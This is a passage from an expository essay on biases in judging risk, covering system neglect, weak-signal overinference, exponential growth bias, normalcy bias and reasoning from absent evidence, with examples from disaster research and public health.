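Participants did not distinguish these cases enough. According to the model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers, people treated a ball from the 60/40 bins as having a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, when the true ratio was 1.5, and a ball from the 90/10 bins as having one of about 5.5, when the true ratio was 9. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, the tendency to respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it.

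The raw answers are less clear-cut. After a blue ball in the most precise and changeable condition, the typical estimate should have risen by 23.1 percentage points but rose by 11.6. In the noisiest and most stable condition, it should have risen by 5.6 points but rose by 2.2. The shortfall was larger in the precise condition in percentage points, but not as a share of the correct rise. Participants also underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. This is consistent with system neglect, which predicts only where underreaction will be greatest.

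In another of the experiments, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the probability of a switch passed 50%. In the most precise and changeable condition, they waited until it reached 90% on average. In the noisiest and most stable condition, they clearly overreacted, starting at an average of 11%.

### Weak and strong signals

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people were less conservative when each item of evidence was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suspected that with weak enough evidence people would update too much instead. Earlier researchers had rarely tested such weak evidence. In a survey covering 21 papers, no experiment with a single symmetric signal had used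 one weaker than a chip drawn from a bag with a 60/40 mix of two colors.

Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, each equally likely, and asked which deck it came from. The decks ranged from almost identical to very different. People made too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones, and they treated the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues described the pattern with a formula:

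perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For someone who starts at 50%, the formula gives these answers:

| Likelihood ratio of the signal | Correct probability | Probability from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 1.8 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 88.4% |

The proposed reason is that people can usually tell whether a piece of news should raise or lower their estimate, but not by how much. Unsure of its strength, they treat it as moderately strong, so they adjust too much for weak news and too little for strong news.

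Basketball fans made the same errors when Augenblick and colleagues asked them to estimate a team's chance of winning. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. The pattern therefore also occurs outside abstract puzzles and when people have money at stake.

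The formula also explains part of the gap between the correct answer of 97% for Edwards's bags and the usual answers of 70% to 80%. If people treated all twelve chips as a single signal, it would predict an answer of about 90%. The rest of the gap suggests that people also have trouble combining signals. Augenblick and colleagues found further evidence of this when people gave three cards less weight than one card of the same total strength. However, everyone in that experiment saw the single cards first, so people may have become more cautious as it went on.

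People also misjudged which evidence was worth buying. When cards cost money, most people bought at least one that was too weak to justify its price. When the cards were strong enough to justify buying three, 81% bought fewer. A plant whose managers chose monitors this way would have too many alarms that add little information and too few decisive tests.

### What this predicts for early signs of disaster

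Disasters are rare, and many of their early signs are ambiguous. Research on system neglect and research on weak signals both suggest that people will tend to overreact to a noisy reading from a plant that seldom fails, so the typical early mistake should be a false alarm. Underreaction should come later, when the evidence is strong and the situation is changing fast. Conservatism therefore explains slow upward revisions better than it explains low first estimates.

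Strong evidence can still leave a rare event unlikely. Suppose one observation should raise an event's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1%. Its likelihood ratio is about 100, five times that of the strongest card Augenblick and colleagues used. If their formula still held, the officer would treat the ratio as about 17 and estimate only 0.17%, just below the 0.2% at which the officer should call the manager. Underreaction alone could therefore make a first estimate too low after an early sign like this, though nobody has tested the formula on evidence this strong or events this rare.

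The theory also assumes that people notice the signal and know which way it points. Augenblick and colleagues say the theory may fail when people ignore very weak information. An operator who never looks at a flickering gauge, or who can't tell whether the flicker means danger, will not overreact to it.

Whether people update too little also depends on the question they are answering. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when judging the hidden state behind the signals and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. An officer might therefore be slow to accept that a tank is failing but raise the forecast of tomorrow's pressure too much. A severity judgment often involves both questions, so an experiment on one of them cannot show which way the whole judgment will err.

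### Growth that doubles

People can accept every observation and still underestimate what comes next if they assume that growth will be linear. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate the growth of something that multiplies by a constant factor in each period.

Suppose malware has infected 100 computers by noon and 200 by 1 p.m., and the number keeps doubling every hour. One forecaster draws a straight line through the first two counts and keeps using it. Another draws a new line each hour through the two latest counts.

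| Time | Infected computers | Line through the first two counts | Line redrawn each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 p.m. | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| 5 p.m. | 3,200 | 600 | 2,400 |
| 10 p.m. | 102,400 | 1,100 | 76,800 |

A forecaster who keeps the old line is soon far too low, but even one who redraws it using all the latest data is still 25% too low every time. The forecaster has to revise upward after each new count. After a few hours anyone could predict the next revision, so the later forecasts count as errors under the test for bias.

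In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to extend rapidly growing series shown as numbers and graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below 10% of the correct value. They did worse when growth was faster. Neither special instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

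*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports more success with an intervention during a real emergency. Its three studies of Americans took place in late March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading quickly. In the first, participants tended to see the growth in cases as linear. In the other two, instructions to avoid this mistake raised people's estimates of the growth, which increased their support for social distancing. The two papers disagree about whether instructions help, but their tasks differed enough that both results could be right. Higher estimates are also not necessarily accurate. A safer remedy is to divide each count by the one before it, since a steady ratio of 2 shows a doubling that can be hard to see from differences of 100, 200 and 400.

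Assuming that growth will continue can also be a mistake. Malware runs out of vulnerable computers, and epidemics slow as people become immune or stay at home. If the only counts are 100 infected computers at noon and 200 at 1 p.m., a steady rise of 100 an hour fits the data as well as hourly doubling does, so 300 is a reasonable guess for 2 p.m. Planning the whole evening around the steady rise is much less reasonable. If the two patterns are equally likely and whichever is true will continue, the average forecast for 10 p.m. is 51,750 infected computers, nearly all of it from the possibility of doubling.

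## Normalcy bias

People can notice every sign of a danger and still underrate it because they interpret the signs as part of an ordinary situation. Disaster researchers call this tendency normalcy bias. For example, someone who smells smoke in an office may assume it is burnt toast. If the bias is real, it acts earlier than conservatism does, because people have no reason to revise an estimate in response to a sign they have already explained away.

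### Where the term comes from

In *Human System Responses to Disaster* (1986), a survey of decades of disaster research, the sociologist Thomas Drabek reported that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. The book's bibliography covers nearly 1,000 studies, according to FEMA's *The Social Dimensions of Disaster*.

In 1994, Haim Omer and Nahman Alon used the term "normalcy bias" for underestimating the probability or extent of the disruption a disaster will bring. They paired it with "abnormalcy bias", underestimating how well victims can cope. An official who doubts that the river will flood has a normalcy bias, and one who withholds the flood forecast for fear of panic has an abnormalcy bias. Both lead the public to underestimate the danger. Mileti and Peek (2000) explain in *The social psychology of public response to warnings* that the fear of panic is mostly unfounded,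 because people panic only in rare conditions, such as a closed room with an obvious source of death and an exit that not everyone has time to reach.

The idea may have appeared earlier in Japan. The magazine American Cop credits Shunji Mikami and Ken'ichi Ikeda of Tokyo University with extensive research on normalcy bias, and the two published an article in an English-language disaster journal in 1985. Mileti and Peek cite that article only on the value of repeating warnings, so their citation does not establish who first used the term.

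### What counts as normalcy bias

An office worker who smells smoke may stay at their desk for several other reasons. One is a sound prior, a well-founded estimate of probability that the worker held before smelling the smoke.

| Explanation | What keeps the worker at the desk |
|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | Taking the smell for burnt toast more readily than the evidence warrants |
| Sound prior | Knowing that most such smells are burnt toast, and giving a fire the right probability |
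| Optimism bias | Accepting that there is a fire, but expecting it to harm only other people |
| Denial | Recognizing the danger and pushing the thought away because it is frightening |
| Freezing | Knowing that there is a fire and being unable to act |

In Bayes' rule, a sound prior sets the odds before the observation, while normalcy bias is an error in the likelihood ratio. The biased worker overestimates how often the smell of smoke would occur on an ordinary day, so the ratio comes out too close to 1. Two workers can therefore start with the same 1% estimate of the chance of a fire, smell the same smoke, and reach very different estimates if only one is biased.

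Many writers use these words more loosely. *When Disaster Strikes* (Robinson and Higgins, 2012) uses "denial" even for people who ignore a warning because earlier ones were false, although it describes that reasoning as quite rational.

People can freeze even when they judge the danger correctly. In 1977, a KLM jet tore open a Pan Am 747 on the runway at Tenerife. The Pan Am passengers had at least a minute before fire engulfed the plane, but 326 of the 396 people on board died, as Ripley (2005) recounts in *How to Get Out Alive*. Some sat still with their hands in their laps, though they probably knew that something was wrong. Ripley also describes experiments by the psychologist Daniel Johnson, in which about 45% of people stopped moving or speaking for at least 30 seconds when he asked them to perform simple but unfamiliar tasks under pressure. Robinson and Higgins suggest that people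 freeze because they have no rehearsed response and too little time to devise one.

### The smoke-filled room

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes the best-known experiment on how people interpret an ambiguous sign of danger. Male students at Columbia University, who expected an interview about city life, were filling in a questionnaire when smoke began to enter through a small vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it. By then it was thick enough to obscure the students' vision.

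Of the 24 students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two of the researchers' confederates, who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it.

The researchers also tested eight groups of three students with no confederates. Someone reported the smoke in three of the groups, or 38%. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, about 98% of the groups would have reported it, because all three students would have failed to do so only 1.6% of the time (0.25³).

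The students who stayed said afterwards that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. They took it for steam, air-conditioning vapor or smog, and two of them suggested it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

These explanations sound like normalcy bias, but three in four of the students who sat alone reported the smoke, which is evidence against a strong version of the bias. Most of the inaction was due to the presence of other people who did nothing. The samples were small, and a student in a psychology laboratory has more reason than an office worker to think that odd smoke is part of the experiment. In a meta-analysis, Fischer and colleagues (2011) confirmed that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

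### Pluralistic ignorance

Latané and Darley's explanation was pluralistic ignorance, in which the members of a group are privately unsure but each one takes the others' behavior as a sign that they are not. In the smoke-filled room, it would develop as follows:

1. Smoke appears, and none of the three students knows what it means.
2. Each would be embarrassed to overreact, so each keeps a calm face and glances at the other two.
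3. Each sees two calm people and concludes that they have judged the smoke to be harmless.
4. Each becomes less worried, and so looks calmer still to the others.

Other people's calm can be real evidence that there is no danger. Suppose a person judging alone would get up in 75% of fires and in 5% of harmless cases. If one such person stays seated, the likelihood ratio for a fire is 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. If two stay seated, it is about 0.07, and a student who had put the chance of a fire at 50% should lower it to about 6%.

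That calculation is correct only if the other two judged the situation independently. If they are calm because they are waiting to see what everyone else does, they would look much the same whether or not there was a fire. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 50%. The student has made the same mistake as an operator who treats two gauges on one damaged cable as independent readings.

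The students may also have kept still for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they thought the smoke was. People in a group can feel less responsible for acting, or can find it embarrassing to be the one who leaves. The students' later explanations suggest that being in a group did change how they saw the smoke, but "I thought it was steam" could also have been an excuse for sitting in it for six minutes.

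People behave similarly outside the laboratory. Robinson and Higgins describe diners who went on eating during a restaurant fire, one of whom later called the smoke and the sirens "a bit uncomfortable really". A team judging a strange fault could guard against pluralistic ignorance by having each member write down an estimate before anyone speaks.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

An official warning is less ambiguous than smoke from a vent, but people still rarely act on it immediately. Mileti and Peek divide the response into six stages. People have to hear the warning, understand it, believe it, personalize it (accept that it applies to them), decide what to do, and do it. They typically repeat these stages whenever new information arrives.

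A failure at any stage of responding to a warning can look like complacency, but normalcy bias mainly concerns the belief stage. People find a flood warning harder to believe on a sunny day, for example, or when they do not see their neighbors leaving. Normalcy bias is not involved when a family misses a siren because the air conditioner is loud, or when someone thinks a 50% chance of a flood means that a flood is unlikely. A failure at the personalizing stage is closer to optimism bias.

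Most people look for confirmation before acting on a warning, which researchers call milling. According to Ripley, Drabek found in 2001 that most people told to leave before a hurricane or flood check with four or more sources, such as relatives, newscasters and officials. Mileti and Peek write that people may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning unless the first clearly explains why they must act immediately. They therefore recommend frequent, detailed and consistent messages from several sources.

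People who repeatedly check for information are not necessarily dismissing the danger. After Mount St. Helens became active, most nearby residents checked the radio at least four times a day for weeks.

People sometimes respond to danger by doing more than officials ask, so disbelief is not universal. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, over ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Robinson and Higgins cite a study of 1,059 people who went to Israeli emergency rooms in connection with Iraqi missile attacks. Only 234 had injuries directly from an explosion. Another 230 had injected themselves with atropine, an antidote to nerve gas, without any exposure to a chemical agent, and seven suffocated because they had left the filters on their gas masks closed. The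 emergency room figures cannot show how common overreaction was, because they leave out people who ignored an alarm and came to no harm.

Past false alarms also affect whether people believe a new alarm. In a 1990 chemical fire at Ephrata, Pennsylvania, 82% of those involved did not evacuate. Robinson and Higgins attribute this to previous experience, which had led workers to expect that the fire would not affect them, although some were close enough to get burn holes in their jackets. They conclude that authorities should do everything they can to avoid false alarms. Mileti and Peek disagree. They accept that people come to ignore sirens that often malfunction without explanation, but argue that a false alarm can improve later responses if officials explain what went wrong. Their advice fits the cost threshold for escalation better, because most warnings of a 1% risk will turn out to be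 false alarms.

### Delay in the World Trade Center

The evacuation of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 is the most closely studied case of delay. The official investigation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included interviews with nearly 900 survivors. Ripley reports that they waited an average of six minutes before heading downstairs, and that some waited up to half an hour. At least 70% spoke with other people before trying to leave.

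Elia Zedeño was on the 73rd floor of Tower 1 when the plane hit. She heard an explosion and felt the building lurch. She told Ripley that she had wanted someone to shout back that everything was fine. Instead, a colleague screamed at her to get out. Even then, she walked in circles looking for things to take with her.

A six-minute delay made little difference to most people who could reach an open stairwell in Tower 1, which stood for 102 minutes after the impact, but a half-hour delay could have mattered a great deal. Survivors took about a minute to descend each floor, so someone on Zedeño's floor who waited 30 minutes would have needed about 103 minutes in all to get out. The investigation found that at least 135 people who seemed to have a way out and enough time never left the towers. Because nobody could interview them, the six-minute average may understate the true delay.

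Much of the delay had causes other than disbelief. The impact destroyed the public address system in Tower 1, as Fire Engineering's *People in Fires* explains, so the occupants had to decide among themselves what to do. In Tower 2, many people were following instructions to stay where they were. Newsday's *What delayed people from leaving the Twin Towers* gives the reasons that Robyn Gershon of Columbia University collected in a survey with 1,444 responses:

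| Cause of delay | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Gathering personal items | 40% |
| Looking for a friend or co-worker | 33% |
| Searching for others | 26% |
| Making phone calls | 18% |
| Shutting down a computer | 8% |
| Waiting for direction | 7% |

Disbelief is not among the published causes, so the survey cannot show how common it was. People who look for a friend or phone home may do so because they think the danger is serious. Shutting down a computer seems more like normalcy bias, but Robinson and Higgins attribute it to habit. People had no routine for leaving in an emergency, so they followed their usual routine.

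A statistical study of the same evacuation fits the disbelief account even less well. In *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, Kuligowski and Mileti found longer delays among people who had noticed more signs of danger, sought more information and done more before leaving, and among those who perceived a higher risk. If disbelief had been the main cause of delay, people who perceived a higher risk should have left sooner. Those who saw more damage may have taken longer because they had more to find out and more colleagues to help. Survivors' memories of the risk they had perceived may also have changed once they knew that the towers had collapsed.

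### The claim that 70% or 80% of people show it

Popular accounts often estimate the share of people who display normalcy bias during a disaster. Modern Survival Blog's *Overcome your normalcy bias* quotes Wikipedia's figure of about 70%. Wikipedia later changed the figure to about 80% but still cited the same 2013 article, io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, which gives a figure of about 70% and does not name a study that measured it.

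io9 lists *Time*, which published Ripley's article, among its sources. Ripley wrote that 10% to 15% of people in disasters stay calm and act effectively, and that another 15% or less become hysterical. Subtracting both groups leaves at least 70%, who do very little and are "stunned and bewildered", a phrase Ripley takes from the psychologist John Leach. The claim may also be partly based on the finding that 70% of World Trade Center survivors talked to others before leaving.

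The 80% could come from Leach's 1994 book *Survival Psychology*, which Robinson and Higgins cite for a range of 65% to 80%. This range also describes people who become indecisive and act as if stunned.

The split is much older. *The emergency reaction questionnaire* (Zsido, Csokasi and colleagues, 2020) traces it to psychiatric interviews that J. S. Tyhurst conducted with disaster survivors. It reports that about 15% of the survivors reacted in an organized way, 15% froze, and 70% showed varying degrees of disorganized behavior. Tyhurst's paper, *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), dealt with psychiatric reactions during and after the impact, when people were already in the disaster.

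No study in this chain supports the claim that 70% or 80% of people show normalcy bias. The figure appears to have begun as an estimate of how many people become disorganized or stunned, and later writers attached it to normalcy bias. But someone stunned by a disaster has usually recognized that the situation is not ordinary. The 70% figure is doubtful even for disorganized behavior, since Zsido and colleagues also cite later studies in which the vast majority of people behaved in an organized way.

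### Whether the term explains anything

When commentators say that residents ignored a flood warning because of normalcy bias, their only evidence for the bias is often that the residents ignored the warning, so the term redescribes what happened without explaining it. It also makes a sensible habit sound like a defect. Michael Lindell, who studies disasters at Texas A&M University, told Ripley that because most people never experience a disaster, disbelief is "the most reasonable reaction" when something bad happens. Leaving at once is not always safer, since staying inside can be the right choice in a skyscraper fire.

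Whether checking is sensible depends on what the delay costs. Suppose that a needless evacuation costs 1, that asking a colleague will reveal whether there is a fire, and that the delay costs 10 if there is one. For someone who thinks a fire is 5% likely, leaving at once has an expected cost of 0.95 and asking first has an expected cost of 0.5, so it is better to ask. For someone who thinks a fire is 50% likely, leaving costs 0.5 and asking costs 5. The escalation formula gives the dividing line if the cost of the delay takes the place of the cost of a miss:

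p = 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%

If the fire is spreading fast and the harm from delay is 100, the threshold falls to about 1%. Consulting four sources may therefore be prudent when a hurricane is two days away, but it is not when a fire is on the same floor.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that normalcy bias, if it means an error in the likelihood ratio, can be distinguished from a sound prior by how people update. People with a sound prior may start with a low estimate of the danger, but they raise it by the right amount when a warning sign appears, whereas people with normalcy bias raise it too little. Conservatism, a general tendency to update too little, predicts the same shortfall, so a test also needs a reassuring sign of equal strength. People who update conservatively will underreact to both signs, while people with normalcy bias will underreact only to the alarming one.

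Suppose everyone initially estimates a 20% chance of danger. The alarming sign has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the reassuring sign has one of 1/9. People who underreact treat these ratios as 3 and 1/3.

| | Estimate after the alarming sign | Estimate after the reassuring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sound prior | 69% | 3% |
| Conservatism | 43% | 8% |
| Normalcy bias | 43% | 3% |

The researcher would have to ask people for probabilities, because their behavior alone doesn't reveal them. Someone who puts the danger at 43% and someone who puts it at 69% should usually both leave, and either might stay to look for a friend. The smoke-filled room and World Trade Center studies recorded behavior and later recollections, but not estimates before and after each sign, so they cannot separate the three explanations. Control-room staff would make better subjects because their gauges have known error rates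 and give both reassuring and alarming readings.

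## Treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence

People also have to judge danger from signs that do not appear. When the duty officer at the chemical plant finds a leak detector silent, the officer has to decide how far to lower the estimate of a leak. Silence is usually some evidence against a leak, but it is a mistake to take any silence as proof of safety. The popular slogan "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a useful reminder of that mistake, but it is wrong as a general rule because it implies that the officer should not lower the estimate at all.

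### Why silence counts as evidence

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) describes someone who looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin and finds none. Tracks are more likely if a bear has visited, so their absence is more likely if no bear has. By Bayes' rule, finding no tracks should therefore lower the probability that a bear has visited, unless the person was already certain.

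Whether missing tracks are evidence that there is no bear depends on how the tracks and the bear are connected. Stephens imagines a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. Anyone who knows about the friend should expect smooth snow whether or not a bear has been there, and so can learn nothing from seeing it. Hearing nothing can even be a reason to raise an estimate of damage. After an earthquake, for example, a town that nobody can reach by phone may be the worst hit.

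Stephens's argument gives only the direction of the change. The size depends mainly on the detection probability, which is the chance that a search or monitor would have found a problem if the problem were there:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − detection probability) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the officer puts the chance of a serious leak at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the detector gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. If it detects 30% of serious leaks, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and lowers the probability only to 7.6%. If it detects 95% of them, the ratio is 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and the probability falls to 0.6%.

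| Detection probability | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of a leak after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| 60% | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.053 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.1% |

The error is to treat the lack of an alarm from a detector that catches 30% of severe events as if it came from one that catches 95%. An officer who makes this error lowers the probability of a severe event from 10% to 0.6%, which is 13 times too low, because the evidence supports 7.6%. Someone who takes the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" literally makes the opposite error. They stay at 10% even when the 95% detector gives no alarm, which is 17 times too high.

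Even the better detector may not justify doing nothing, because the remaining 0.6% chance of a serious leak is still three times the officer's 0.2% threshold for waking the manager. The detector would have to catch more than 98% of serious leaks for the lack of an alarm alone to justify letting the manager sleep.

Accurate alarms can also lead staff to trust a monitor's silence too much. An alarm from the 30% detector multiplies the odds of a leak by six, while silence reduces them by only about a quarter. Staff who remember that every recent alarm was real may conclude that the detector is reliable, and then treat its silence as strong evidence that there is no leak.

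Repeated checks help if each one has an independent chance of catching the leak. In that case, ten silent checks by a detector that catches 30% of leaks are slightly stronger evidence that there is no leak than one silent check by a detector that catches 95%. But if the detector misses leaks because it is in the wrong place, the tenth check adds almost nothing to the first.

### Clean records and small trials

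A long run without accidents is a form of silence too. Suppose a valve has the same chance p of sticking every time it closes. The chance that it closes n times without sticking is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is close to

p = 3/n

When no failures have been observed, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 closings without a failure, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 closings are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to 0.2% takes 1,500 closings without a failure.

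The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions people care about, and that somebody would notice every failure. If inspectors notice only 30% of failures, 300 closings provide no more evidence than 90 fully monitored ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 3.3%.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no significant difference between two treatments. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave the trial only a 5% chance of producing a significant result if a worthwhile difference existed. By the usual convention, a trial also has a 5% chance of producing one when there is no difference. The detection probability therefore equaled the false-alarm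 rate, as in the first row of the table, and the lack of a significant result provided no evidence that a worthwhile difference was absent. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their margin of error included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Altman and Bland also describe how such readings of inconclusive trials long delayed recognition of the value of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had found a significant benefit, but all the trials combined showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

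### Not looking and not being able to see

Suppose solvent has leaked from a plant into a river, and a spokesperson announces that there is no evidence of contamination downstream. This is good news if chemists have tested a hundred samples with a method that rarely misses solvent. The announcement would be equally true, but not reassuring, if nobody had taken a sample, or if the chemists had taken theirs an hour after the leak although solvent needs a day to reach the sampling point.

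If nobody looked, the chance of a positive result was zero whether or not the river was contaminated, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change. Stephens accepts that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right in this case, and gives the example of a drug whose side effects nobody has investigated. The samples taken too early also have a likelihood ratio of 1, but this is easier to miss because people did test the river and have a negative result to report.

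After bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease, emerged in cattle in 1986, British officials repeatedly told the public that there was no evidence it could pass to humans. Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, points out that these statements were true for years, but diseases of this type can incubate for decades. Human cases could not have appeared so soon even if people were already infected. In August 1995, Altman and Bland listed BSE among the risks for which people should not take comfort from a lack of clear evidence. The government announced in March 1996 that the disease had passed to humans.

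Cummings contrasts this with scrapie, a related disease of sheep. In 1987, Brown and colleagues completed a 15-year study in France and a review of the world literature, and found no sign that scrapie had ever infected a person. They could conclude that it had not, because a search that long and broad would probably have found human cases if there were any. Others then argued that BSE would not infect people either because it resembled scrapie, and this argument became central to official risk assessments even though the search had not looked for BSE.

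### How people reason from silence

The argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Philosophers have traditionally classed it as a fallacy, but Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, argue that its strength depends on the probabilities involved. Suppose the organizer of an office picnic reports that Smith hasn't declined. This means very little if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming.

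In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 72 students rated arguments based on a source's silence on a scale from 0 to 10. The source was a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive or a train timetable. The students always found silence less convincing than a direct positive statement, but the size of the difference depended on the source. Hahn and colleagues had chosen sources that differed in completeness, but they did not report how complete the students thought each one was, so the results fit the theory without testing it closely.

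Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, tested how people decide whether an event that has not occurred is possible but hasn't happened yet, or will never happen. In two experiments, people's decisions depended on how surprising the absence was, as a simple Bayesian model predicts.

People also consider why a source is silent. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, gave 325 people stories about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reform had failed, and more so when the politician was the finance minister than a junior member who might not know. They also drew a stronger conclusion when the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street.

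In the largest of these studies, Cummings gave 879 people eight short accounts, each including an official health statement that there was no evidence of some risk, and asked whether they accepted the conclusion the statement suggested. The accounts varied in whether the available evidence was complete enough to show a problem and in whether anyone had searched it thoroughly. These are the two parts of detection probability, since a problem has to leave a trace and someone has to find it. Half of the accounts described real cases and half invented ones.

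| Evidence available | Search | Accepted, invented case | Accepted, real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Thorough | 68.4% (asthma drug) | 71.4% (scrapie) |
| Complete | Limited | 33% (food additive) | 17.6% (genetically modified food) |
| Incomplete | Thorough | 16.6% (food poisoning) | 25.3% (swine flu vaccine) |
| Incomplete | Limited | 10.3% (factory effluent) | 20% (BSE) |

Participants clearly distinguished a good search of good evidence from everything else. One participant compared BSE to asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after exposure. However, the BSE result is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks, because participants were questioned long after 1996 and could have known the outcome.

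These experiments are good evidence that people can reason about silence. But the researchers gave participants information that most emergencies don't provide, such as how thorough the search had been, or who was silent and why that person might know, or they used familiar sources such as a timetable. A duty officer looking at a quiet panel usually isn't told how likely the detector is to pick up a problem, and may not know that it covers only half of the pipes or that a new solvent does not trigger it. People are probably most likely to lose track of detection probability when nobody tells them what it is or when it has changed since they learned it, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

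Researchers who read a medical trial can see how many patients it had, but they have to work out what effects it could have detected. *'Flawed' use of non-significant data 'killing further research'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at Manchester, Oxford and Arkansas, who found that academic papers still routinely treat non-significant results as proof of no effect, 31 years after Altman and Bland warned against this.

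### The phrase "no evidence of"

Officials often say there is "no evidence of contamination" without saying whether anyone searched for it or whether the search could have found it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication* criticizes journalists for using the same words for plausible claims that nobody has yet tested and for false ones, such as the claim that vaccine complications killed 45,000 people. Cummings thinks health officials like the phrase because it is safe for them to use. It is literally true, and listeners infer that there is no risk without the official having to say so.

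On 12 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) knew of 41 confirmed cases of a new coronavirus in the Chinese city of Wuhan. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), published that day, reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission" and added that the authorities had followed up 763 close contacts without finding another infection. If the follow-up would have caught every infection, the rule of three puts the upper bound on a contact's risk at about 0.4%. But WHO did not say how likely the follow-up was to detect an infection. It reported laboratory tests only for suspected cases, so the follow-up may have missed contacts with mild symptoms or none.

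There was already some evidence in December 2019 that the virus spread between people. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes a family that doctors in Wuhan saw late that month. The mother had visited the market linked to the outbreak. Her husband and son had not, but their chest scans showed similar patterns. The panel considers the December evidence suggestive but not definitive. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers.

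### Whether officials should state only what they can confirm

WHO's wording has a reasonable defense. The panel explains that WHO's established principle was to base advice on the balance of evidence, much of which came from the Chinese authorities. If WHO had wrongly announced that the virus was spreading between people, it could have prompted needless restrictions on travel and trade and made its next warning less credible. Also, when an agency passes on every suspicion, the public cannot tell which ones it has checked.

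This is a good reason not to assert that transmission is happening, but a poor reason to act as though it isn't, because confirming a fact takes far more evidence than justifying a precaution. Suppose an official puts the chance that a new respiratory virus spreads between people at 50%, and contact follow-up has the same error rates as the 30% leak detector. Finding no infections would lower the estimate only to 42%. That is too uncertain to announce that the virus is spreading, but far above any sensible threshold for protecting hospital staff.

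The panel argues that WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. Because this was advice about what to do, WHO could have given it without claiming anything unconfirmed. Hindsight may have made the advice look more obvious to the panel than it was, but WHO's own staff had similar expectations at the time. According to WHO's *Archived: WHO Timeline - COVID-19* (2020), it issued guidance on 10 January that recommended precautions for health workers, based on experience with earlier coronaviruses. On 14 January, its technical lead said that limited transmission between people might have occurred and that this would not be surprising. WHO's experts had not taken the lack of evidence to mean that the virus wasn't spreading between people, but someone who read only the notice of 12 January could easily have done so.

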